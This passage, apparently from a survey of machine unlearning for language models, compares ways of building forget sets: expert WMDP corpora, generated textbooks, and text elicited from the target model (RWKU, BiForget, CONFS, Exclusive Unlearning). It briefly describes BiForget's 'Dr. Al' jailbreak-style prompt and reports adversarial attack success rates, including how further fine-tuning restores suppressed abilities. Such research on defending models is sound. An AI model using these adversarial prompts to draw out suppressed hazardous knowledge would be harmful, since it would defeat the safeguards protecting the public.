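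Academics and consultants wrote multiple-choice questions on the chosen subfields, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question. Two more experts checked the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive content. Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biosecurity questions from the public set and kept them as a private test. The models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This is evidence that training against milder text also suppressed more dangerous knowledge, as far as multiple-choice questions can measure it.

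Li and colleagues built the forget set from existing texts, not from the questions. For biosecurity, they collected the papers they had used to write the questions from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For cybersecurity, they crawled GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documents, and kept the passages most relevant to their topics. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the gain in safety would be worth the loss of general ability, and questioning the model would not have resolved that uncertainty.

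They warn that a badly specified forget set will cause unlearning to remove too much or too little. They also gathered retain sets from biology and computing, but their method worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They think this is because a retain set on the same subject can reteach the model what the forget loss has just removed. Maini and colleagues instead expected text close in meaning to the forget set to make a good retain set. Neither view is obviously wrong, since Wikitext did little to preserve the model's knowledge of introductory virology.

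Later researchers have mostly taken these choices as given. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses the WMDP corpora as its forget set and Wikitext as its retain set. Many unlearning methods are therefore still used to remove what a few experts judged hazardous in 2024.

### Using the book itself

To make a model forget a copyrighted book, a developer can cut the existing text into passages and use those as the forget set. The Harry Potter novels are the usual test case. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget them in 2023, but Maini and colleagues note that later researchers found information about the books remained.

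Excerpts are less suited to removing all knowledge of the Harry Potter books, since fans, reviewers and encyclopedias have written about the same characters in different words. A page of a novel is also mostly ordinary English, so training against it can make the model worse at dialogue and description without causing it to forget the name of Harry's school.

### Writing a textbook from the name of a subject

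Expert curation is slow and expensive. WMDP's questions alone cost more than $200,000 to develop, and the result covers only the subjects that its experts chose. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, propose handing most of the work to a language model. The user types the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity", and a program does the rest in three steps:

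1. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, names ten subdomains of the subject.
2. For each subdomain, it lists 20 points that a textbook should cover at each of four reading levels (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), which makes 800 points.
3. For each point, it writes five textbook chapters, or 4,000 chapters in all.

The program then splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

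The reading levels and subdomains make the text varied, as intended, but they also bring in some odd material. One passage in the biosecurity set explains how different cultures look after their health and mentions the place of tea in Asian daily life. Another recommends that policymakers consult indigenous communities. A passage in the Harry Potter set treats spells and potions as a meeting of modern and traditional medicine.

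An attacker would learn nothing from the tea passage, and its presence exposes a weakness in the method. "Biosecurity" names a protective field, so a textbook about it will contain plenty of the defensive knowledge that Li and colleagues had tried to leave alone. The user still chooses the subject, but GPT-4o-mini's output determines what the forget set covers. A person can read the result before training, but reading 20,000 sentences closely enough to find the ones that don't belong would take much of the effort that the method was meant to save.

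### The textbook against other sources of text

Zhu and colleagues compared their textbook with several alternatives. The expert sets were the WMDP corpora. For the keyword sets, they used GPT-4o-mini to generate five subdomains and then 20,000 key facts about them, with no reading levels or chapters. The filtered sets were existing documents that fell under a broad heading. For cybersecurity, they also tried CTFTime, which other researchers had scraped from write-ups of hacking contests.

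The comparison used two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and three unlearning methods: RMU, Representation Rerouting (RR) and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). Like RMU, RR works on the model's activations, turning those on forget text away from their original direction. ELM instead changes the model's next-token probabilities on the forget text. All runs used Wikitext as the retain set.

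To rank the results, they combined forgetting and damage into one score,

$$U=-\tfrac12 S_f+\tfrac12 S_r,$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the WMDP questions and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests. These are MMLU, the trivia questions of TriviaQA and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. For each forget set, they searched over training settings, took the three with the best scores and averaged them. A model that fell exactly to guessing with no other damage would score about 32 in biosecurity. In cybersecurity, where the models knew less to begin with, it would score about 20 for Mistral and 23 for Llama3.

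| Subject | Model and method | Expert | Textbook | Keyword | Filtered | CTFTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Mistral, RMU | 24.5 | 22.4 | 13.7 | 21.0 | – |
| Biosecurity | Mistral, RR | 29.4 | 21.5 | 19.2 | 11.1 | – |
| Biosecurity | Mistral, ELM | 18.8 | 13.5 | 8.4 | 14.9 | – |
| Biosecurity | Llama3, RMU | 28.4 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 4.9 | – |
| Biosecurity | Llama3, RR | 26.3 | 21.4 | 2.8 | 22.9 | – |
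| Cybersecurity | Mistral, RMU | 19.7 | 19.5 | 22.1 | 10.5 | −1.4 |
| Cybersecurity | Mistral, RR | 2.0 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 4.2 |
| Cybersecurity | Mistral, ELM | 13.9 | 14.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Cybersecurity | Llama3, RMU | 18.1 | 17.3 | 4.1 | −6.9 | 4.4 |
| Cybersecurity | Llama3, RR | 22.9 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 9.1 |

The table omits Llama3 with ELM because the scores Zhu and colleagues report for that pair are inconsistent with the accuracies listed beside them. Their biosecurity scores for RMU may also be off by up to three points, since the reported MMLU accuracies don't quite match the averages.

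In biosecurity, the expert papers scored higher than the textbook in every row of the results table. The gap was widest for Llama3 with RMU, where the expert set cut accuracy on the WMDP questions from 0.710 to 0.278 and the textbook cut it only to 0.492. General ability hardly changed in the textbook run, so the textbook scored lower because forgetting was incomplete. These results count against the paper's description of the textbook as comparable to expert-curated data.

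The test favours the experts, though, because Li and colleagues built their biosecurity forget set from the papers that the test questions were based on, whereas GPT-4o-mini was given only a one-word subject. Questions from an independent source would make the comparison fairer and might well narrow the gap.

In cybersecurity, the expert set and the textbook came within a point of each other in four of the five rows. The exception was Mistral with RR, where the expert set reduced the GSM8K score from 0.502 to 0.037, while the textbook reduced it only to 0.477. Expert selection evidently does not guarantee a safe forget set, even when the experts were careful about the subject matter.

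The plain keyword set scored highest for Mistral with RMU on cybersecurity, at 22.1, ahead of the set from the three-step pipeline. Most of its lead comes from accuracy falling to 0.230 instead of 0.244. Both figures are below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the difference does not indicate more complete forgetting. All three leading sets appear to have worked in this case, so the keyword set, the easiest of them to make, was good enough.

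Elsewhere, the keyword sets were unreliable. On Llama3 with RMU, the biosecurity keyword set caused no forgetting, with accuracy going from 0.710 to 0.712. Zhu and colleagues also found that the keyword and filtered sets had almost no effect in early trials on Mistral with Yuan and colleagues' equal-probability loss. In the same trials, the expert set cut biosecurity accuracy from 0.675 to 0.388, and the textbook cut it to 0.488.

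The filtered sets are a weak baseline because they were so broad. The biosecurity set came from a search for "Biology" and the cybersecurity set from a search for "Computer Science". Because the biosecurity set covered biology in general, unlearning it with RR lowered Mistral's accuracy on MMLU's college biology questions from 0.729 to 0.250, the rate expected from guessing. Even so, the filtered set scored slightly higher than the textbook in two of the five biosecurity rows, so the paper's claim that the textbook consistently outperforms the alternatives is too strong.

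A forget set on the right subject can still damage unrelated abilities, as CTFTime did. With RMU, it lowered Mistral's cybersecurity accuracy to 0.270, close to guessing, but also lowered its GSM8K score from 0.502 to 0.045. On Llama3, GSM8K fell from 0.753 to 0.018. Mistral's MMLU score barely changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would not have noticed that the model had lost most of its ability to do school mathematics. One possible reason is that contest write-ups are step-by-step solutions full of numbers and code, and training against them may disrupt how the model handles worked solutions in general. The GitHub passages in the expert set could have had the same effect on Mistral with RR.

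The combined score also doesn't reflect some damage to knowledge close to the target. For Mistral with RR on cybersecurity, the textbook scored higher than the keyword set (20.3 versus 18.7). But accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 0.660 to 0.337 with the textbook, and only to 0.517 with the keyword set. A company that wants its model to keep helping people secure their computers might prefer the keyword set despite its lower score.

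The forget set that looks more relevant to a subject does not always give better unlearning. Zhu and colleagues asked two large language models to compare 5,000 pairs of passages and choose the one more relevant to the subject. In biosecurity, both models preferred the textbook to the expert papers, although the expert papers gave better unlearning in every row of the table. An excerpt from a technical paper may look less relevant to "biosecurity" than a paragraph that uses the word, yet be closer to the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove.

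### A textbook against the novels

The textbook worked much better as a forget set than excerpts from the Harry Potter novels. With RMU on Llama3, the excerpts cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the novels from 0.756 to 0.368, but also cut the GSM8K score from 0.753 to 0.206. The textbook cut accuracy on the questions to 0.262, close to chance, and left GSM8K at 0.733. With ELM on Mistral, accuracy on the questions fell from 0.717 to 0.539 with the excerpts and to 0.360 with the textbook.

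Zhu and colleagues report another large win on Mistral with RMU, but their figures don't support it. They report a 38% loss of general ability for the excerpts, but the three accuracies in the same row imply a loss of about 3%.

The consistent results make sense because the test measures knowledge of facts about the wizarding world, which a textbook states one after another and the novels mention in passing. But the test doesn't measure whether the model can still recite a chapter, which a publisher would probably complain about first. The excerpts may still be the better forget set for preventing that.

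### Whether varied text helps

Zhu and colleagues attribute the textbook's results partly to its variety. To test this, they removed the steps of the pipeline one at a time. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores each passage by how many short word sequences it shares with the others, so a lower value means less repetition. The scores in this table are averages over the five model-method pairs listed above.

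| Text generated with | Self-BLEU, biosecurity | Score, biosecurity | Self-BLEU, cybersecurity | Score, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdomains, reading levels and points | 0.758 | 18.9 | 0.811 | 18.9 |
| Subdomains and reading levels | 0.880 | 13.9 | 0.880 | 18.9 |
| Subdomains only | 0.899 | 13.5 | 0.903 | 19.3 |
| Subject name only | 0.930 | 15.1 | 0.930 | 18.1 |

Each step made the text less repetitive. In biosecurity, the full pipeline also gave the best average score, but in cybersecurity the scores hardly differed.

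Even the biosecurity result is less robust than the averages suggest. Nearly all of the full textbook's gain over the simplest version comes from Llama3 with RR, where it scored 21.4 against 5.0. Across the other four pairs of model and method, its average lead is less than one point. With RMU, the simplest and most repetitive text did better on both models, at 26.8 against 22.4 for Mistral and 20.3 against 15.5 for Llama3.

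The unlearning method seems to matter here. On Mistral, ELM did about six or seven points better with the full pipeline than with the simplest text in all three subjects, including Harry Potter. ELM works on token probabilities, so it plausibly needs text with varied wording. RMU may need less variety because it pushes the activations for all forget text towards the same random vector. This explanation is a guess that fits the results, which cover only two models and include some unusable figures.

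The size of the set also doesn't explain the results. In these experiments, an RMU run took at most 100 steps with four passages each, so it used no more than 400 of the 20,000 passages. An RR run used up to 1,600 and an ELM run up to 6,400. A developer who plans to use RMU could have a person read every passage that the model will train on, which removes one objection to generated text.

### When the target model writes the textbook

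Zhu and colleagues tested whether the pipeline needs an outside model like GPT-4o-mini to write the text. They had Mistral and Llama3 each write a full textbook on biosecurity, then used RR to unlearn each textbook from each model. A textbook written by the model that will unlearn it is already a kind of elicited set, although the prompts ask for general teaching material and aren't designed to find out what the model knows about a particular item.

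The most effective forget text is not always the text the target model would write itself. Mistral's biosecurity accuracy fell furthest with its own textbook, from 0.675 to 0.272, compared with 0.318 with GPT-4o-mini's textbook and 0.494 with Llama3's. But Llama3's own textbook was the least effective of the three on Llama3, lowering accuracy from 0.710 to only 0.531, compared with 0.447 for Mistral's and 0.377 for GPT-4o-mini's.

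Llama3 wrote the least effective biosecurity textbook for both models, including Llama3 itself. The quality of the writing, or how closely it matched the hazardous material, seems to have mattered more than which model's knowledge it expressed. For Harry Potter, it made little difference which model wrote the textbook. Llama3's accuracy fell from 0.756 to 0.252 with its own textbook and to 0.241 with Mistral's.

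A 7-billion-parameter model can write a usable forget set, which is encouraging for developers who can't send their data to an outside company. The result is only weak evidence that a forget set should come from the model that will unlearn it.

### What an outside author cannot see

Kim and colleagues object to authored forget sets because of forget-set misalignment, the mismatch between the listed facts and what the model knows. TOFU can't show how serious this problem is, because its listed facts match the model's knowledge by design.

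In the textbook comparisons, RMU with the keyword set cut biosecurity accuracy from 0.675 to 0.457 on Mistral but had no effect on Llama3. The expert set worked on both models, so Llama3 was not simply resistant to RMU. Testing the keyword set on Mistral alone would not have revealed its failure on Llama3. The two models may have differed in what they knew, but the same training settings may also just have suited one of them better.

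A defender of authored sets can reply that the removal request determines what belongs in the forget set, regardless of the model's outputs. Suppose a court orders a company to delete a man's home address, and the model outputs "I don't know" when engineers ask where he lives. Leaving the address out of the forget set for that reason would be reckless, because a differently worded question might elicit it later. The man's other details also don't belong in the set just because the model outputs them when asked, since nobody requested their removal.

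Writing a forget set without consulting the model still has a drawback. With gradient ascent, training on a listed fact that the model never learned risks damaging the model for no benefit. That is a reason to choose a gentler forget loss or to check the list against the model before training. The court's order still determines what the company must delete, regardless of the model's answers.

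## Forget sets elicited from the target model

Someone who needs to remove information from a model often doesn't have the text the model learned it from. Many developers build on downloadable models, which usually come without their training data. Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) add in *Reveal and Release* that the data a model should forget are often private, rare or legally regulated, which makes them expensive or impractical to obtain. A patient who wants her medical history removed might have to send it to the company again so that engineers could train the model to forget it.

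Even someone with access to the training data would need the model's answers to learn how much of the data the model retained, in which wordings, and what false details it attaches to a person's name. Those answers are also what a stranger querying the model would see. Using them as the forget set should avoid some of the large steps that gradient ascent wastes on answers the model almost never gives.

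### Prompting for text about a person

RWKU, a 2024 benchmark by Jin, Cao and colleagues, covers 200 public figures with popular Wikipedia pages. It supplies neither the training text about them nor a retain set. Kim and colleagues describe RWKU as building a forget set by prompting the target model for factual text about each person. Fill-in-the-blank sentences, questions and adversarial prompts then test whether the unlearned model can still produce the facts. Questions about closely related subjects test whether unlearning also damaged other knowledge.

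The content of an elicited forget set depends heavily on the prompts. Kim and colleagues give examples of RWKU-style questions about Donald Trump, such as how his communication style affected public trust and which controversies most affected his image. A model can answer these at length while stating few definite facts. Xie and colleagues object that RWKU uses fixed, hand-written templates in a single pass, which may elicit only a narrow part of the model's knowledge.

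Kim and colleagues measured how much an RWKU-style procedure finds, using a model that had learned 400 question-answer pairs about 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The procedure generated 4,000 pairs but covered only 15.8% of the originals, or about 63. Roughly 1,030 of the generated pairs matched an original, about 16 for each original found, so generating more text of the same kind mostly repeated the same facts.

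### Searching for better instructions

Xie and colleagues replace the fixed templates with an automated search. They score an instruction by the text the target model writes in response to it, combining relevance $\tau$ and diversity $v$ in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\text{Score}=\left(\frac{\alpha}{v}+\frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{-1}.$$

A low value of either relevance or diversity lowers the combined score. Relevance is measured separately with a method chosen for the target, such as a toxicity classifier or a test of whether a program runs correctly. Diversity is the Vendi score, calculated from the similarities between all pairs of texts. For $n$ texts, the Vendi score is 1 if they are all the same and $n$ if they have nothing in common.

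The search has two loops. In the inner loop, a small neural network learns to predict which instructions will score well and picks the next one to try. The target model then uses the best instruction to generate a batch of text for the forget set. The outer loop repeats the search, measuring diversity against everything collected so far, so the next instruction should elicit something new.

For toxicity, however, the best instructions from the three rounds were nearly identical, and all asked for a response that was "toxic and insulting". Most of the variety in the 89,497 samples must therefore have come from the prompts, which Xie and colleagues took from two existing toxicity datasets after discarding the original responses. To elicit code, they used programming exercises from another existing dataset, MBPP. Their method elicits only the answers, and existing questions are harder to find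 when the target is one private person. They acknowledge that the search does not always find good instructions.

The unlearning step is also unusual. Instead of lowering the probability of the collected text, Xie and colleagues train a small module of parameter changes that makes the model better at producing it, then subtract that module from the model. They train a second module on the retain data and add it to repair the damage. After $t$ rounds, the parameters are

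$$\Phi_t=\Phi_0-\mu_0F_0+\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\lambda_iR_i-\mu_iF_i),$$

where $\Phi_0$ is the original model, $F_i$ and $R_i$ are the forget and retain modules, and $\mu_i$ and $\lambda_i$ set how much of each to use. The researchers choose these weights by testing the model after each change, which takes repeated trial runs.

On Llama 3 8B, this procedure cut the share of programming exercises solved from 69.3% to 0.3%, and accuracy on school mathematics from 74.4% to 65.1%. Subtracting a module trained on the dataset's own solutions just once did almost as well, reducing the two scores to 1.9% and 65.2%. For coding, self-generated text therefore had little advantage over existing text.

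Xie and colleagues also compared the two sources more directly, by subtracting one module and adjusting its weight until both sources produced similar forgetting. For toxicity, they measured general damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Perplexity rose from 7.2 in the original model to 7.8 after unlearning with self-generated text and 10.4 with external text. In a second task, the model had to stop recognizing names of people but keep recognizing organizations, concepts, places and dates. Its average score on the other categories fell from 0.464 before unlearning to 0.280 with self-generated text and 0.228 with external text.

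This is good evidence for elicitation, because a forget set can seem less damaging just because it caused less forgetting. The toxicity match was not exact, though, since the self-generated set left a toxicity score of 0.342 and the external set 0.325. The paper's main results also give the external module a score of 0.448 at almost the same perplexity, which makes the size of the advantage uncertain.

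### Whole domains and single statements

A model writes toxic text or code whenever a prompt calls for it, but it may reveal a particular fact only when someone asks the right question. *From Domains to Instances* proposes BiForget, a method that tries to find such questions for a whole domain. The target model first lists important concepts, characters and events. A program inserts each one into prompt templates, such as a request to explain its significance in two or three sentences, and collects the model's answers at several temperatures. GPT-5 wrote the templates once in advance, but the target model writes all the text in the forget set.

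To measure the set's diversity, the program converts each text into a vector and calculates the average distance between all pairs of vectors. It stops collecting text when this average changes by less than 0.001 between two checks. This shows that the mixture of text has become stable, but not that the model has run out of new facts. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the growing set, so the average can settle while the model can still produce new facts.

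A second stage uses adversarial prompts to elicit knowledge that ordinary prompts do not. One prompt describes a villain called Dr. Al, who is explaining his plan and is about to reveal what he knows about the subject. Some of the outputs are stories about this scenario. Two published examples contain little that anyone would want a model to forget. In the one from the Harry Potter forget set, Harry negotiates a contract with Dr. Al, and in the one from the biosecurity set, Dr. Al boasts and laughs maniacally beside an operating table.

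The second stage also asks the model for question-answer pairs and keeps those in which even the least likely tokens have fairly high probability. This filter borrows from membership inference, a way of testing whether a text was in the training data. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that such tests perform near chance on the training data of large language models. The filter is better understood here as a test of the model's confidence, since the model wrote the text itself.

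*From Domains to Instances* also makes a mathematical case for using the target model as the writer. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of text that the model should forget, and $q$ the distribution of the generated text that stands in for it. If similar texts give similar gradients, then

$$\lVert g(q)-g(p_f)\rVert\le L\,W_1(q,p_f),$$

where $g$ is the average gradient, $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change from one text to another, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The target model trained on the original data, so the argument goes, and its text should therefore be closer to $p_f$ than another model's text and give a better gradient.

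The inequality holds, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The paper assumes that the target model's text is closer to the original, which may be false for a subject the model has only partly learned. Even if it is true, the inequality only gives an upper limit on the error, and one source of text can have a lower limit than another and still produce a larger error. The mixed results of Zhu and colleagues, who had two models write their own biosecurity textbooks, also suggest that the target model is not always the best source of text.

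The experiments give the method some support. On biosecurity, BiForget's text with RMU cut the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 71.1% to 26.5%, close to random guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.7%. With the expert WMDP corpus, the two scores were 28.4% and 59.1%. In cybersecurity, the expert corpus did better with all three unlearning methods. The widest gap was with ELM, where accuracy fell from 47.2% to 27.1% with the expert corpus but only to 33.9% with BiForget.

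*From Domains to Instances* attributes the cybersecurity result to the model's weak knowledge of the subject, which limited the quality of the text it wrote. But a model that knows little should have little to forget, so its own text should be enough to cover what it knows. A likely explanation is that multiple-choice questions let a model recognize answers it could not have written unprompted. An elicited set can miss such knowledge, and the expert papers and code may include it.

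For Harry Potter, BiForget's forget set contained about half as much text as the novels and did less damage to retained knowledge in some settings, but the damage was still severe. With gradient ascent and a KL retain loss, the model scored 20.7 on retained material after unlearning with BiForget's set and 12.0 after unlearning with the novels, while a retrained model scored 74.5. Unlearning with the novels removed more knowledge of the plot, leaving a score of 10.1 on plot questions compared with 14.8 for BiForget.

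When the request concerns a single statement, BiForget has the target model rephrase it and adds the new versions to the original. The request already specifies the fact, so the model contributes only new wordings. On the smallest TOFU task, which covers two authors, the rephrased set raised forget quality from 0.27 to 0.33 with NPO and from 0.08 to 0.92 with OBLIVIATE, an unlearning method by some of the researchers who developed BiForget. On the task covering 20 authors, forget quality rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with NPO but only from 0.81 to 0.82 with OBLIVIATE.

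### Turning free recall into separate facts

Generated passages are hard to check because each one mixes facts with ordinary prose. Kim and colleagues instead reduce the model's answers to short facts. They call the method CONFS, for Confession-to-Forget-Set, and illustrate it with a model's claim that Donald Trump's education was a B.S. in economics from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. The claim would pass through the five steps like this:

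1. **Free recall.** The program gives the target model only the name and asks it to list everything it remembers, including less common details. It does this five times, and the education claim appears among the answers.
2. **Triplets.** GPT-4o rewrites each claim as a subject, a relation and an object. The education claim contains several facts, so GPT-4o can split it into one triplet for the school and another for the degree.
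3. **Follow-up questions.** GPT-4o decides whether an object has another attribute worth asking about, such as the year of the degree. The target model then gives a value or replies that it doesn't know.
4. **Question writing.** GPT-4o turns each triplet into a question whose answer is the object, for example by asking which university Trump attended as an undergraduate. If a follow-up produced a new value, GPT-4o writes a second question for it.
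5. **Consistency check.** The target model answers every question five times. A smaller model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the recorded one, and the program drops the pair if the average is 0.7 or more.

Building a set for one TOFU author takes about four minutes on a single processor. The paper describes the follow-up step as recursive, but the published algorithm queries at most one extra attribute per triplet and does not continue from the new value. The consistency check is more lenient than its name suggests. If the smaller model's scores are all fully certain, a pair is kept even when three of the five new answers contradict it, because the average contradiction score is then only 0.6, too low to remove the pair.

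Kim and colleagues compared the sets with the 400 original TOFU pairs to see what each step contributes. They used GPT-4o to judge whether two pairs stated the same fact, which required both the attribute and its value to match. The simplest alternative was to ask for as many question-answer pairs as possible in one prompt.

| Forget set | Pairs | Originals covered | Pairs that match an original |
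|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs requested in one prompt | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| CONFS before follow-up questions | 634 | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| CONFS after follow-up questions | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| CONFS after consistency check | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

Most of the gain in coverage comes from the first two steps. The follow-up questions add 123 pairs but cover only about 12 more originals. The consistency check then removes more than half of the pairs, but coverage rises slightly. This may be because the judge compared each original with only the three most similar pairs, and removing other pairs made room for a good match among those three.

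### CONFS against the original data

Kim and colleagues then unlearned the 20 authors with each forget set and used the original 400 pairs as their "gold standard". Unlike the retrained model, this standard shows only the result of applying an unlearning method to the exact text the model learned from. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers after unlearning. Before unlearning, that average was 0.990 on the forget set and 0.989 on the retain set.

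| Forget set | Gradient ascent: forget | Gradient ascent: retain | Gradient difference: forget | Gradient difference: retain | NPO: forget | NPO: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.448 | 0.843 | 0.318 | 0.353 |
| CONFS | 0.372 | 0.621 | 0.521 | 0.781 | 0.443 | 0.681 |
| RWKU-style | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.633 | 0.768 | 0.634 | 0.580 |
| Pairs requested in one prompt | 0.540 | 0.527 | 0.716 | 0.759 | 0.562 | 0.454 |

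Gradient ascent on the original data, the gold standard, lowers the probability of retained answers by 0.658, almost as much as it lowers the probability of the answers the model should forget (0.687). CONFS causes slightly less forgetting and much less damage to retained answers. This may be because the original answers are full sentences in the same style as the retained ones, whereas CONFS answers are often one or two words, such as "Taipei". Training against a whole sentence also suppresses the phrasing it shares with sentences about other authors.

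With gradient difference, which adds a retain loss, the original data do better than CONFS on both measures, with a lower forget probability (0.448 versus 0.521) and a higher retain probability (0.843 versus 0.781). CONFS has better ROUGE-L scores in the same runs, slightly lower on the forget set (0.497 versus 0.518) and clearly higher on the retain set (0.833 versus 0.655). So CONFS can compete with the original data, but the results do not show that it is better in general.

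The runs also stopped at different levels of forgetting, whereas Xie and colleagues matched those levels in their comparison. CONFS contains 300 pairs and the original set contains 400. If every set received the same number of passes, the model received a third more updates from the original set, which may explain some of the extra damage.

CONFS has a clearer lead over the other two elicited sets, with a lower forget probability and a higher retain probability than either under all three methods in the table. The refusal training results are less informative because ROUGE-L on the retain set fell from 0.981 to below 0.05 with every forget set, including the original data. These models had apparently stopped giving useful answers to almost any question.

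The consistency check seems to protect retained knowledge more than it improves forgetting. Without it, NPO lowered the forget probability to 0.359 instead of 0.443, but it also lowered the retain probability to 0.499 instead of 0.681. This fits the idea that training against answers the model does not reliably give increases collateral damage.

Kim and colleagues also tested CONFS on CLEAR, which adds synthetic faces to the fictitious authors in TOFU and uses a model that accepts images. Gradient ascent destroyed most of the model's knowledge with every forget set, lowering the retain probability from 0.181 to 0.031 or less. With gradient difference, CONFS lowered the forget probability from 0.183 to 0.114, while using the original data as the forget set left it unchanged.

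The TOFU and CLEAR models learned their facts during a short, deliberate round of training. The only test on knowledge of real people, which used the first ten people in RWKU, gave much smaller differences. With gradient ascent, the unlearned model's ROUGE-L score on questions about the target fell from 0.521 to 0.065 with RWKU's own forget set and to 0.060 with CONFS. The exception was refusal training, where RWKU's set left the score at 0.525 but CONFS reduced it to 0.368, with some loss on related subjects (0.488 versus 0.529). CONFS may have helped most with refusal training because that method depends on which questions the forget set contains, and the CONFS questions are short and factual, like the test questions.

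### Stable errors and missing facts

About 171 of the 300 final CONFS pairs match no original pair. Because the authors in TOFU are fictional, these pairs cannot be facts from another source. Some are parts of longer original answers, which the strict comparison does not count as matches. Others are probably guesses that the model makes consistently. The check cannot remove these guesses because it tests whether an answer is stable, not whether it is true.

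Kim and colleagues reply that stable errors belong in the forget set because the model will repeat them to users, whatever their source. They count a fact as memorized if the model reproduces it consistently when prompted, and they argue that no one can establish its source without the training data. This is a good answer for privacy requests, since a person the model falsely describes as a convicted fraudster has even more reason to complain than one whose real address it reveals. It does not help a developer who has to remove the influence of particular documents, because the error may not have come from those documents.

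A more serious problem is that CONFS covers only 37.8% of the 400 original pairs, which leaves about 249 uncovered. Kim and colleagues say this figure understates the coverage, because one original answer may contain several facts that CONFS spreads over several questions. They inspected the uncovered answers and found that more than half have at least one part in the CONFS set. That could still leave up to about 124 with no part covered.

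Kim and colleagues are also generous in what they count as partial coverage. One original answer states that the author Rajeev Majumdar was born in Dhaka, and the nearest CONFS question asks which city he is located in. For Behrouz Rohani, who was born in Tehran, CONFS asks where he lives. Training against these pairs may weaken the link between each man and his city, but neither question asks for a birthplace. They correctly note that they judged every method by the same rule, so CONFS still has the best coverage among the elicited sets. But a person requesting deletion would care more about the facts that every method missed.

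CONFS also depends on GPT-4o for structuring. GPT-4o could add its own facts, although the prompts tell it to use only what the target model wrote, and using it would require sending private details to an outside company. To test this dependence, Kim and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with two small open models that a developer could run privately. The F1 score, which balances coverage and matching pairs, fell only from 0.402 to 0.382 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.373 with Llama-3.1-8B.

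This answers the privacy objection reasonably well. It is weaker evidence on whether the structuring model adds facts, because that model is unlikely to know anything about TOFU's fictional authors but may know a lot about Donald Trump. The consistency check gives some protection, since the target model has to give a compatible answer, but an added fact that the target model also knows would pass. Including such facts might even make the forget set more complete.

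CONFS also works only for knowledge that fits into triplets. Kim and colleagues write that long narratives and procedures, among other things, would need a different format. For example, a recipe for a toxin depends on the order of its steps, which a set of separate facts about the ingredients could omit.

### Forgetting everything except a chosen domain

A developer could avoid the problem of missing facts by giving up on listing what to forget. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, specify only what the model should keep, such as medicine or mathematics, and train it to forget whatever else it says. Their forget loss is an average over text $x$ that the model generates itself:

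$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)]=\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_u)-T\log V .$$

Here $p_u$ gives equal probability to every possible text of $T$ tokens, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the model towards choosing tokens at random. The full objective is $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where the retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the chosen domain.

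This differs from the unfiltered training that has no effect on average, because that result assumes the samples are fixed once drawn. In this loss, changing the parameters also changes which texts the model samples, so the full gradient is $\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)]$. A step against this gradient tends to lower the probability of common texts and raise that of rare ones, which flattens the distribution.

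Sasaki and colleagues collected the text by having the model write both sides of a conversation, with 64 tokens for the user's message and 128 for the reply. They used 40,000 samples. After unlearning, the model produces gibberish for forgotten subjects, so a separate check detects near-random output and replaces it with a fixed refusal.

Exclusive Unlearning was tested on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that was supposed to keep only its medical abilities. Before unlearning, adversarial prompts drew harmful answers about 52% of the time. Training against 40,000 examples of harmful text reduced this to 21–23%, and Exclusive Unlearning reduced it to 0.3% or less. Average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions fell only slightly, from 36.7% to 36.1%. Forget sets generated by the model itself also produced stronger forgetting than passages from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large collection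 of mixed text.

Moderately diverse sampling worked best. The main experiments used temperature 2 and chose each token from the 100 most likely. At temperature 0.7, where the samples were more repetitive, adversarial prompts succeeded about 20% of the time. At temperature 2 with any token in the vocabulary allowed, they succeeded 56% to 62% of the time, no better than before unlearning. Text sampled this way is probably too close to random to represent what the model knows. A fairly wide range of settings between these extremes worked well, and temperature 1 worked as well as temperature 2.

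Varied questions mattered more than long answers. Cutting the user's message from 64 tokens to 16 raised the success rate of adversarial prompts to between 33% and 40%, but cutting the reply to 16 tokens made almost no difference. This supports the methods that focus mainly on finding new things to ask.

The method removes nearly every ability outside the chosen domain. A 7-billion-parameter model that kept its medical knowledge went from solving 71.3% of school mathematics problems to 0.4%. Sasaki and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for specialized products. It is also poorly suited to removing a fact within the domain the model keeps. They found that the model often failed to forget general questions about health and biology because they resembled the medical training data, and it could retain a patient's records for the same reason.

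The forgetting was also easy to reverse. When Sasaki and colleagues trained the model further on 400 ordinary instruction examples, the attack success rate rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

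## Sampling new answers throughout unlearning

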